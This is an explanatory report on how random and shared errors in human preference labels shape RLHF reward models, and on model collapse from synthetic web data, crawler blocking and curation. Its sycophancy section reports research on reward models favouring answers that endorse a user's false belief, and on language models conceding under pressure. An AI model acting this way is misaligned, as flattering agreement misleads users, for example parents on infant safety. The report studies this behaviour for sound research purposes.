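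This test favors the clean model because that model was judging its own choices. Wu's clean labels were also noisy, since the researchers who made the dataset agreed with its raters only about 63% of the time. Wu did not run full reinforcement learning, and production reward models are usually much larger than the two in the experiment. A program flipped the labels, so the results show how a given amount of error affects a reward model, not how much error synthetic media causes.

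### A shared bias can reverse the order

Now suppose the correct answer about honey is better by 1.0 on the reward model's scale, so that careful raters would choose it 73% of the time. The wrong answer is more fluent, and raters treat that as worth an extra 1.5. This puts the wrong answer ahead by 0.5, so it wins 62% of comparisons. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly will give the wrong answer the higher score.

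The table shows how often most raters would choose the correct answer, depending on how many of them judge the pair.

| Raters | No errors | 20% random flips | Shared bias of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 38% |
| 5 | 88% | 75% | 28% |
| 25 | 99% | 92% | 10% |
| 101 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Under 1% |

Even when raters don't copy each other, hiring more of them doesn't remove a bias they share. As with copied labels, it only makes the company more confident in the wrong answer.

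The bias reverses only some comparisons. If the correct answer is better by 2.0, it still wins 62% of the time. If both answers are equally fluent, the bias cancels out. The risk is greatest when a fluent false answer is compared with a less fluent true one that raters would only slightly prefer on its merits.

A bias can also affect the scores when only some raters have it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters whose judgement changes because of stressful work, but the same arithmetic applies to any shared influence. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from affected raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer. The overall preference for it then rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. In the Bradley-Terry model, this creates a gap of 0.12 between the scores of that kind of answer and the alternative.

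Tuning can turn that small gap into a large change in behaviour. With ideal optimization, the odds of the favoured answer are multiplied by

exp(change in score gap / strength of the penalty)

If the penalty's strength is 0.1, a gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by about 3.3. A model that would otherwise give the two answers equally often would give the favoured one 77% of the time. A stronger penalty would reduce the effect. These numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their idea as a hypothesis to test, with no measurements from working raters.

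A large workforce can give false reassurance because raters who share an employer, a region and a schedule may make correlated judgements. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average bias harder to measure precisely, but does not make it larger.

### How a bias towards agreement grows in training

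The clearest analysis of a shared bias concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. Suppose a parent writes, "I think honey is fine at six months," and one answer agrees while another corrects the parent. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when raters' choices between such answers would make the trained model more sycophantic.

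Their method uses only pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, it takes the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, which is the score gap the Bradley-Terry model would need to match those odds. It then averages these gaps. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the average is above zero, agreeing answers get higher scores on average, and a small amount of tuning makes the language model more sycophantic. If the average is below zero, the same tuning makes it less sycophantic.

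This average and a simple count of the raters' choices can favour different answers. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be absurd. They choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons. But the gap is +0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average is about −0.09 and light tuning would favour correction. A few cases in which raters firmly reject a falsehood can therefore outweigh many in which they slightly prefer one. With stronger tuning, the average matters less and a handful of very high-scoring answers can decide the outcome.

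The effect also depends on how the model answers before tuning. If it almost always corrects the parent, there are few agreeing answers for the reward to reinforce. The same bias changes the model's behaviour much more if it agrees with the parent about half the time.

Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions with a user's wrong suggestion added. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On about 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score. When the researchers sampled several answers to these questions and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of answers sampled. The same procedure reduced sycophancy on questions where the reward models favoured correction.

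So the reward models they tested favoured correcting the user on most questions, and optimization made the model more truthful on those questions. The experiment doesn't show where the bias on the other questions came from, because the researchers measured the reward models and not the raters whose labels trained them. A reward model may favour a false answer because it can't identify the true one. Their theory also assumes unlimited labels and perfect optimization, which no real project has.

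Still, they cite earlier evidence that raters are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness. Raters may find agreement more supportive, or may share the user's misconception, which synthetic media could plausibly have encouraged.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop tuning from increasing sycophancy, but they did not test it in training. To use the penalty, a developer would need to detect agreement reliably and know which of the users' beliefs were false.

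### Whether real raters' errors are random

Real labels probably contain both random errors and shared biases. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people on Prolific compared pairs of chatbot answers and sometimes had to justify their choice. On four of each person's 20 comparisons, the justification page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants noticed 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

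One participant chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

Psychologists call this choice blindness, and Wu takes it as evidence that people partly construct their preferences when asked for them. The 91% of swaps that people missed is not an error rate for labels, because the participants had already made their choices and a normal rating screen doesn't swap the answers afterwards. The page also showed only one answer, so they had to remember the other. In 34.5% of the swaps, their reasons fitted the answer they had originally chosen, which suggests that they remembered something of it. In 21%, the reasons clearly came from the swapped-in answer, and most of the rest were too vague to tell. Language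 models classified the reasons, with some manual checks.

Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models, telling each that it had chosen the answer it had rejected. Nine accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. Some models seem to have relied on the reasons they had written. When Wu had the models first give a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still caught nearly every false claim. Most of the 15 models were much worse at resisting pressure. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but told it that the other answer was much better, the median model switched answers 91% of the time. Many of these models are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

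A more direct sign of unstable judgement is a rater giving different scores to the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in two public datasets. In one, a rater had scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting from the chatbot, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In the other, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, and in 16.7% of cases a rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

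The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If such errors were purely random, removing the least consistent raters would make the averages less noisy without shifting them in a particular direction. Errors that look random in one person's ratings may therefore add up to a bias across the group.

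This doesn't show that the consistent raters were right. A person who rates almost everything 100 will look very consistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and high harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues had no correct harm ratings to compare with, and they leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also studied ratings of single items, and choices between two answers may be more stable. Their results do show that choosing whose labels to keep can change what counts as harmful in a dataset.

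Screening raters in advance would probably not solve the problem, because their demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. Inattention doesn't seem to fully explain the inconsistency, since it remained among raters who passed attention checks.

### Correcting for errors

If errors are random and equally common on every pair, a developer who knows the flip rate can undo their effect by reversing the earlier formula:

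true preference = (observed preference − e) / (1 − 2e)

With an observed preference of 0.68 and a flip rate of 0.2, this gives back 0.8. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a way to build the same correction into the training loss:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss for the recorded choice − e × loss for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2e)

Suppose the reward model scores answer A 1.39 higher than answer B. The ordinary loss is 0.22 if the label is A and 1.61 if it is B. With a flip rate of 20%, the corrected losses are −0.24 and 2.07. If the rater preferred A, the label will be A 80% of the time and B 20%, so the average corrected loss is 0.22, the same as it would be without flips. The correction fails at a flip rate of 50%, where it would require dividing by zero.

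Methods designed for random label errors can fail when the errors follow a pattern. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained language models directly on preference pairs after flipping some labels, at random or in a way that favoured shorter answers. When the length-based flips reached 20% or more, a method designed for noisy labels did worse than ordinary training. The researchers' method, which gives less weight to pairs that seem unstable during training, did better, but it separated good labels from bad ones only roughly. When 20% of labels were flipped at random, only 30% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth had flipped labels.

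Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, allow the error rate to differ from one item to the next. Their method uses labels that approve or reject a single answer, such as likes and dislikes, and has not yet been extended to pairs. For each answer it estimates two error rates: a, the chance that people reject the answer if it is good, and b, the chance that they approve it if it is bad. The method has three steps:

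1. The developer collects a small set of labels known to be correct. In the tests, this was 5% of the training data.
2. A small network guesses a and b for every other answer and uses them to estimate what the correct label would have been. It then compares these estimates with the known correct labels of similar answers, and adjusts its guesses until the two sets match as closely as possible.
3. The reward model trains on all the uncertain labels, with a loss corrected by the estimated error rates.

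The estimate in the second step comes from the formula

recovered label = (recorded label − b) / (1 − a − b)

where approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0. Suppose raters approve 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, so that a is 0.1 and b is 0.3. An approval then becomes 1.17 and a rejection becomes −0.5. These are strange values for a single label, but they average exactly 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones.

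Pan and colleagues tested the method by adding errors to three datasets with a program that was more likely to make mistakes on some answers than on others. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions of the correct labels and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Dataset | No correction | One error rate for all answers | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.19 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
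| UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

CleanRM also had a higher R² than the 20 other noise-correcting methods, though its lead over the best of them was small on UltraFeedback (0.483 compared with 0.470). Better reward models led to safer language models. On HarmBench, a test of whether models resist harmful requests, the safety score of one tuned model rose from 0.67 with uncorrected labels to 0.79 with CleanRM.

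The method's guarantee requires a + b to be less than 1 for every answer, which means raters must approve an answer more often if it is good than if it is bad. If raters approve 70% of fluent answers whether or not they are true, then a is 0.3, b is 0.7 and the correction divides by zero. Those labels contain no information about truth, so no method can recover it from them.

Raters can do even worse than this. After RLHF with a task-specific reward, Wen and colleagues' raters misjudged 58.5% of the reading model's answers. If about half of those answers were right, the two error rates added up to about 1.17, which would break the assumption that they total less than 1. CleanRM's tests can't show how often this happens in practice, because a program created the label errors in them.

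The small set of correct labels is just as important. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that these error rates generally can't be worked out from the uncertain labels alone. If 62% of raters prefer the false answer about honey, their choices don't show whether they share a mistake or have a genuine preference. The researchers suggest getting correct labels through expert audits or by having people label the same items repeatedly. Repeated labelling removes random errors, but if everyone has read the same false claim about honey, that claim will end up in the set the method treats as correct.

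## Model collapse and web-scraped training data

AI-generated pages can also reach a model without a rater reviewing them, when a developer's crawler collects them for pretraining. The best-known concern is model collapse, in which models get worse as they learn from earlier models' output. This can also happen in models much simpler than language models.

### A bell curve that learns from its own output

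Suppose someone measures the heights of 100 adults and fits a bell curve to them. The curve is defined by its mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The person then throws the measurements away, draws 100 invented heights from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats.

The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the data most probable. It sets the variance to the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. This is slightly too small on average, because a sample's points lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. With n points, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n) times the variance of the curve they came from. Each round starts from the previous fit, so the losses multiply:

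expected variance after t rounds = (1 − 1/n)^t × original variance

With 100 points, the curve loses 1% of its variance each round on average, so about 37% is left after 100 rounds. Most chains keep less than that, because a few that keep much more raise the average. Half keep less than about 13%. Larger samples slow the loss. With 10,000 points, the curve would lose only about 1% of its variance over 100 rounds.

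The mean drifts too, because no real measurements remain to correct it. If heights had a standard deviation of 10 cm, the mean would typically be off by about 8 cm after 100 rounds. Very tall and very short people would also disappear from the curve.

Rare facts can be lost in a similar way. Suppose that one page in 1,000 about feeding babies mentions infant botulism, and that the next model learns from 1,000 new pages, each with the same chance of mentioning it. There is a 37% chance that none of them does. A model that copied the frequencies in its data would then never mention infant botulism, and neither would later models trained only on its output. Real language models generalise, so they don't copy frequencies this exactly, but the example shows why rare knowledge is at more risk than common knowledge.

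### How the idea became famous

Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) summarises the three sources of error they identified: a finite sample misses rare cases, a model may be unable to represent the true pattern exactly, and training may not find the best model available. Only the first applies to the bell curve.

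They also tested OPT-125M, a language model that is tiny by current standards. They trained it further on Wikipedia text, then trained each successor on its predecessor's output. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes the results from an early version of the paper. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, rose at first and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level. Later models produced more of the text that the original model would have given a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced.

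### Eight definitions of collapse

Whether the OPT-125M result counts as model collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. The table shows whether the result meets each one.

| A model collapses if... | Does the OPT-125M result count? |
|---|---|
| its error on real data rises catastrophically | Depends on what "catastrophic" means |
| its error rises at all | Yes |
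| its error keeps growing without limit | No |
| the variety of its output shrinks towards zero | Unclear |
| extra training data helps less than it used to | Unclear |
| distinct kinds of real data vanish or blur together | No |
| rare data vanish | No, according to Schaeffer and colleagues |
| it produces things that real data would never contain | Yes |

Whether later models lose rare data is debatable. If they increasingly produce text to which the original model assigned a high probability, they may well be losing low-probability text.

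Two teams also disagreed about whether the same graph showed model collapse. Alemohammad and colleagues had repeatedly trained an image generator on a mixture of data that included its own pictures of faces. Its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that the levelling off showed collapse had been avoided, because they defined collapse as error that never stops growing. Both descriptions fit the graph, but a developer would probably still consider doubled error a problem.

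### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued mainly that the early experiments discarded too much data. Old human-written pages stay on the web after a model is trained, so developers can still use them alongside new machine-made ones. The team proved that, in a simple prediction problem called linear regression, expected error stays bounded if developers keep the original data and add each new synthetic batch to it. According to *Success Can Still Fail* (2026), their experiments also included controls for the growing amount of training data. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens the linear regression result by showing that error grows without limit with probability one if new data replace the old, while accumulating the data almost surely prevents this.

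The heights show why. Suppose the person keeps the original 100 measurements and adds 100 invented heights each round. The second batch is half of the pool, the third is a third of it, and so on, so each batch's random error moves the mean less than the one before. The variance of the error in the mean approaches

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ...) = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times what it was after the first fit. The mean would typically be off by about 1.3 cm however many rounds followed, compared with 1 cm at the start and 8 cm after 100 rounds of replacement.

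But the person would still have had a better estimate by using only the 100 real measurements. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) proves more generally that accumulation cannot improve on the first fit without fresh real data. Keeping old data can therefore prevent runaway error, but a model also needs new information from outside to improve.

### Why a small synthetic share might still matter

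Dohmatob and colleagues are much more pessimistic. In *Strong Model Collapse*, they argue that even a small share of synthetic data can do lasting harm. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) report in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* that as little as 1% was enough in an experiment with a small GPT-2 model and a collection of children's stories.

This claim is mostly about what happens as a dataset grows. Suppose the true average height is 170 cm, but 1% of the records come from a faulty source that averages 180 cm. The average of all the records will approach 170.1 cm. With 100 records, random error of about 1 cm hides the 0.1 cm bias. With a million records, random error is only 0.01 cm, and the faulty source accounts for nearly all the remaining error. Collecting more of the same data no longer makes the average more accurate, which is collapse under the fifth definition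 in the table.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error keeps growing over many rounds, so both teams can be right. The important difference is that in Dohmatob and colleagues' theory, the synthetic data has a fixed fault. If later models learn from fresh human data and improve, their synthetic pages should improve too, and the harm may fade. A mistake that every model makes would be closer to the fixed fault in the theory.

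### When accumulation fails

In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) study maximum likelihood estimation for a wide range of models when no human data is added after the first batch. They prove that training each new model on all the data so far is enough to keep it close to the true distribution, even as the human share shrinks towards zero, provided that the models meet certain smoothness conditions and each batch is large enough. The necessary batch size grows only slowly with the number of rounds of training.

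Without those conditions, keeping the original data may not be enough. The paper constructs a family of models as a counterexample, in which the first fit is excellent and the second has a substantial chance of being bad. It suggests that neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately. The counterexample rules out a general guarantee that accumulating data is safe, but it doesn't show that chatbots are about to fail.

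A chatbot also learns from other companies' chatbots. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network in which arrows show which models learn from which. It defines collapse as a model's error being much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. Error stays under control if there is a path from a reliable source to every model, even through other models. A model that learns from a closed loop with no such path can collapse.

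### How much fresh human data is enough

Any fixed share of fresh human data may be enough in the long run, even if nobody can tell which examples are human. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove this for bell curves. Each round, they add a mixture of human and synthetic data to the pool and fit a new curve to all of it. The curve approaches the truth if the following sum grows without limit:

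sum over rounds of (human share of the new batch × that batch's share of the whole pool)

If the batches are the same size, each new batch's share of the pool falls roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these terms is infinite, and it is still infinite after multiplying each term by 5%, so a steady 5% of human data is enough for the curve to reach the truth. If the human share fell at the same rate as the batch's share, the terms would be 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which have a finite sum, and the curve would never get there.

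Learning can take a very long time, though, when most new data are synthetic. For estimating a mean, Amin, Bie and colleagues found in *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) that synthetic data barely affect the speed of learning until they exceed half of each new batch. Beyond that point, the variance of the error falls in proportion to t^(−2h), where t is the number of rounds and h is the human share. If h is 10%, halving the variance takes 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many when all the data are human.

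The problem can be worse in classification. Amin and colleagues describe a simple task in which the previous model supplies some of the labels. If it supplies more than half, its wrong labels can outnumber the correct ones, and standard training stops improving the new model. They prove that, without limits on computing power, other algorithms could still learn the right answer with any amount of contamination short of 100%.

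*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) extends the theory to many kinds of model. It finds that error falls at a rate set by the model's normal learning speed or by the share of human data, whichever gives the slower rate. When estimating a mean, the turning point is also a human share of one half. Models that normally learn more slowly can tolerate a smaller human share before contamination slows their learning further.

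They also continued training a small language model for 50 rounds on Wikipedia text and its own output. With no fresh human text, the variety of its writing fell almost to zero and its predictions got steadily worse, but with 10% human text, variety held up and predictions kept improving. This is encouraging, but their proof doesn't cover the usual objective for training language models, and the experiment started from a model already trained on plenty of human writing.

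These thresholds should be compared with the synthetic share of new data. Dolezal and colleagues estimate that share at 35% for new sites, and Graphite estimates it at about 50% for new articles. These estimates suggest that new data may be close to the point where learning slows. The comparison is rough because developers discard many pages and measure training data in tokens rather than pages.

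### Models that prefer the likely answer

Most of these results rest on the assumption that a model's output faithfully reflects what it has learned. But companies often lower a chatbot's "temperature" setting, which makes likely words even likelier. If a model gives one answer a probability of 10% and the only alternative 90%, a temperature of 0.8 reduces the 10% to about 6%. Because this loss isn't random, a larger sample won't correct it.

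Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, study training that includes this effect. With accurate training, their equation implies that the share of an answer settles where

learned share = synthetic share of new data × share in the model's output + human share of new data × share in human writing

The table shows the effect on a view that appears in 10% of human writing, if models run at a temperature of 0.8 and there is only one alternative view. For comparison, the middle column shows Amin and colleagues' result for estimating a mean from faithful samples.

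| Human share of new data | Extra rounds needed to halve the variance of the error | Eventual share of the 10% view |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | About 2 times as many | 8.8% |
| 50% | About 2 times as many | 6.8% |
| 25% | About 4 times as many | 3.8% |
| 10% | About 32 times as many | 1.5% |

Even when most of the data comes from people, the minority view becomes somewhat less common and never fully recovers. It doesn't vanish, so this is a milder problem than total collapse. The example assumes that everything models write ends up on the web and that people don't edit any of it.

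Marchi and colleagues argue that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work suggested, especially when there are many rare outcomes. If the rarest outcome had a probability of one in a million, their condition for guaranteeing that a model won't collapse would require more than a million human examples for every synthetic one. But the condition is only shown to be sufficient, so failing to meet it doesn't mean that a model will collapse.

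How long collapse takes also matters. Schaeffer and colleagues consider a model that copies frequencies and learns only from its predecessor's output. The expected number of rounds before it permanently produces a single outcome is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by a measure of its variety. For web-sized data, that would take trillions of models. This is a good reason not to worry about total collapse, but a fact that appears on only a handful of pages could disappear within a few rounds. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some rare data to be lost, although they can't say how much. They think catastrophic or endlessly growing error is unlikely if developers keep their old data. Schaeffer was one of Gerstgrasser's co-authors, so this isn't a neutral assessment of that dispute, but later theory mostly supports it.

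### Synthetic data that developers add on purpose

Developers now deliberately add large amounts of synthetic text to pretraining data. They know where it came from, choose its share of the mixture, and can remove it if the model gets worse. Much of it is human-written pages that a model has rephrased, so people still supplied most of the information. Synthetic text that a crawler collects from spam sites has none of these advantages.

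Kang and colleagues ran one of the largest tests. They trained more than 1,000 language models, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of data, on ordinary web text, synthetic text or mixtures of the two. A model with 7 billion parameters had written three kinds of synthetic text:

- web pages rewritten in clear, Wikipedia-like English
- web pages rewritten as questions and answers
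- new textbook chapters based on topics from web pages.

Training on rewritten web pages did no obvious harm. At larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained only on web text. The best share of rewritten pages tended towards about 30%. Training on rewritten pages alone was no better than training on web text.

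Textbooks alone did notably worse. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, while one with two-thirds textbooks stayed behind. Kang and colleagues say that mixtures with textbooks showed patterns the collapse literature predicts, but these results are less negative than that suggests.

These results suggest that synthetic data does not always make a model worse. However, the web text in the comparison was unfiltered, so part of the benefit may have come from cleaning up messy pages. The experiment also covered only one round of training on synthetic data and measured how well models predict text, not whether they get facts right.

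*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) used a tougher comparison, a carefully filtered web dataset called DCLM. The researchers had small models rewrite web pages in four formats, then trained new models on the results and gave them 12 tests. Training on DCLM alone gave an average score of 13.77.

| Format of the rewritten pages | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web text |
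|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

All four formats beat DCLM when mixed with web text, but only the maths problems did so without it. The team used the same formats to build FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion synthetic tokens. In a separate test that varied the share of synthetic data, scores peaked at 60% to 80%, about twice the share Kang and colleagues recommend. The two teams used different prompts and measured success differently, so there may be no single best share.

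Some losses don't show in the average scores. Models trained on the synthetic formats did much better on reading comprehension but worse on two tests of common sense, HellaSwag and PIQA. Niklaus and colleagues think ordinary web text has a variety of language that rewriting removes.

The rewritten pages had a related problem called "template collapse". When asked for 10,000 maths problems, the model Qwen 3 started 7,619 of its outputs with the same word, "Problem:". Another model, SmolLM2, followed instructions less reliably but produced 1,897 different openings, and its data trained better models. A developer can spot such repetition and choose another generator, but nobody is checking for it on the open web, where millions of people use the same few chatbots.

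### Evidence from the polluted web

A direct test of accidental pollution would train models on web data that differed only in the amount of unlabelled machine-made text. The company Hugging Face came fairly close in 2024 while building FineWeb, an open dataset of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, *The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024).

In a blog post about the project, Hugging Face compared the snapshots by date. After basic filtering and removing near-duplicates, the team trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters on each snapshot, for a total of 192 models. Some snapshots produced much better models than others, and the most recent snapshots did well. To see whether these contained more synthetic text, the team counted words and phrases that ChatGPT often used, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". The count was roughly stable until early 2023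 and then rose steeply.

The team concluded that synthetic text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even have helped. This conclusion is reasonable, but the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Snapshots differed for unexplained reasons, the phrases were only a rough guide to the amount of synthetic text, and its share was probably much smaller in early 2024 than it is now. The team also warned that the result might not hold for much larger training runs.

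The benchmarks were a poor test of the harms that seem most likely. They covered common sense and school-style knowledge, so a model could do well on them while losing rare facts, repeating a popular mistake about honey or writing with less variety. Other experiments suggest what to look for, although most involve deliberate training loops:

- **Facts.** Low perplexity shows that a model predicts text well, not that it remembers what the text said. *ForTIFAI* (2025) proposes a separate test with five questions about each paragraph of the training data. Applied to rarely mentioned subjects, such a test could detect the loss of rare knowledge.
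- **Diversity.** Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Briesch and colleagues, who repeatedly added both new real data and synthetic data to a language model's training set. Its output stayed mostly coherent but became less varied. In *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026), the range of words that a model considered likely narrowed well before standard scores got worse.
- **Skills.** *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) reports that four families of programming models all scored below their starting points after five rounds of training on their own code. Reviewing the code before training changed how far they fell but did not prevent the decline.

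These results make a gradual loss of variety more plausible than a sudden failure. They don't establish how much variety, if any, models in use have already lost because of web pollution. Developers also change their filters, architecture and training methods with every new model, and improvements from these changes could hide any loss.

### What crawler blocking does to the mix

The theory depends on fresh human data, but some of the people who produce it are withdrawing it. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that crawlers should not visit. Compliance is voluntary, but studies have found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl complied.

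*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examined the million most visited websites. In August and September 2025, 10.6% fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's. Among the top thousand sites, a quarter blocked OpenAI's.

Blocking on this scale would raise the overall share of machine-made pages only slightly. Suppose 24% of pages are machine-made, and one in ten human-made pages is blocked but no machine-made pages are. The machine-made share would rise to about 26%.

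The bigger concern is that reliable news outlets are the most likely to withhold their human-written pages from training data. Using reliability ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of news outlets with high factual standards blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 8.4% of those with mixed standards and 3.7% of those with low standards. Politically neutral outlets also blocked it more often (58.0%) than left-leaning (19.6%) or right-leaning ones (4.1%).

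The mixture of content in FineWeb has changed in the expected direction. Between its 2020 and 2025 data, the share of tokens from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The reported share of hyperpartisan content rose from 19.3% to 24.8% on the right and from 18.9% to 22.4% on the left. The hyperpartisan figures are too high to be shares of a general web dataset, so they probably have a different base, and the direction of change is more informative than the levels. Blocking may not be the only cause, since publishing also changed a lot in those five years.

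A shift like this could matter more than the synthetic share. Wang and colleagues proved that if the human data have a constant bias, repeated training converges on the biased version of the world. Fresh data then prevent collapse but don't make the model accurate. If careful medical sites blocked crawlers and forums full of honey remedies did not, a model could still learn the wrong advice from a steady supply of human writing.

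Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no general fall in quality. The share of FineWeb's tokens that an automatic classifier rated as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then. But the classifier's rating reflects whether a text looks educational, not whether it is true, so a fluent machine-written explainer might score well even if it is inaccurate.

Developers can also keep pages they collected before a site blocked them. More than 20% of the tokens in FineWeb's educational subset from before 2024 came from sites that now block Common Crawl. These copies preserve earlier knowledge but contain no new reporting or medical advice, which some companies pay for. *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* have all allowed OpenAI's crawlers while blocking others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing agreements. The loss of reliable new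 pages may therefore do the most harm to developers who rely on free public archives.

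## When people choose which model outputs are trained on

Most theories of model collapse assume that a model's output goes straight into the next model's training data. But people often select outputs first, which is called curation. For example, they pick one of Midjourney's pictures or post only the chatbot answers they like. JourneyDB, a dataset of Midjourney images, contains only pictures that users picked to enlarge. Curation can keep bad outputs out of later models' training data, but it also trains those models on people's preferences, even without a reward model or paid raters.

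### A slight preference, repeated

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) derived the long-term effects of this selection. In their theory, a model produces a few outputs, a person picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. The chance that a person picks each output follows the Bradley-Terry model, extended to more than two options.

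Suppose a model can give only two answers, A and B, and gives each half the time. People see two answers at once, and when they see one of each they choose A 60% of the time. In a quarter of cases both answers are A, so the pick is A whatever happens. In half of cases there is one of each, and A wins 60% of those. A therefore makes up 25% + 30% = 55% of the picks, and a new model that copies its training data faithfully will give A 55% of the time. In general,

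next share = share + (2 × win rate − 1) × share × (1 − share)

A's share rises from 50% to 55%, 60% and then 65% over the first three rounds. It reaches 89% after ten rounds and 99% after twenty, even though people who see both answers still choose B 40% of the time. The share keeps rising because each round applies the same mild preference to output that earlier rounds have already shifted toward A.

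Ferbach and colleagues prove a general version of this. The average reward (how much people like the outputs, on an exponential scale) rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so progress slows as the variance shrinks. Eventually only the best-liked outputs remain, and any that tie keep their original proportions relative to each other. The loop can't produce a better answer that the first model never gave.

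A's share rises faster when people have more options to choose from. With four options, it would rise to 57.5% in the first round, and with a very large number it would rise to 60%. In that last case, t rounds of curation have the same effect as RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/t. Training on a web full of hand-picked outputs could therefore act like slow, unplanned RLHF.

### How real data limits the drift

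Suppose half of each round's training data is real and contains A and B equally often. The real data lowers A's share towards 50% while the picks raise it, and the share settles at about 55%.

Let A be a fluent answer that wrongly recommends honey for a baby's cough, and B a correct but plainer answer. The arithmetic is the same, because it depends only on which answer people choose, whether or not they are right. An even split between A and B is unrealistic in this case, so the last column of the table assumes that 10% of human writing on the subject recommends honey.

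| Real share of each round's data | A's final share if human writing is evenly split | A's final share if 10% of human writing favours A |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 52% | 11% |
| 50% | 55% | 12% |
| 25% | 64% | 19% |
| 10% | 79% | 55% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

Current estimates put the machine-made share at about a quarter of all pages and half of new articles, as in the first two rows. At those levels, a mild preference for the honey answer would add only one or two points to its share, which is fairly reassuring about the present web. A strong preference would matter more. If people chose the honey answer 90% of the time, its share would settle at 25% with half real data. Both calculations assume that people picked every synthetic page from a pair of candidates, which is certainly untrue of spam.

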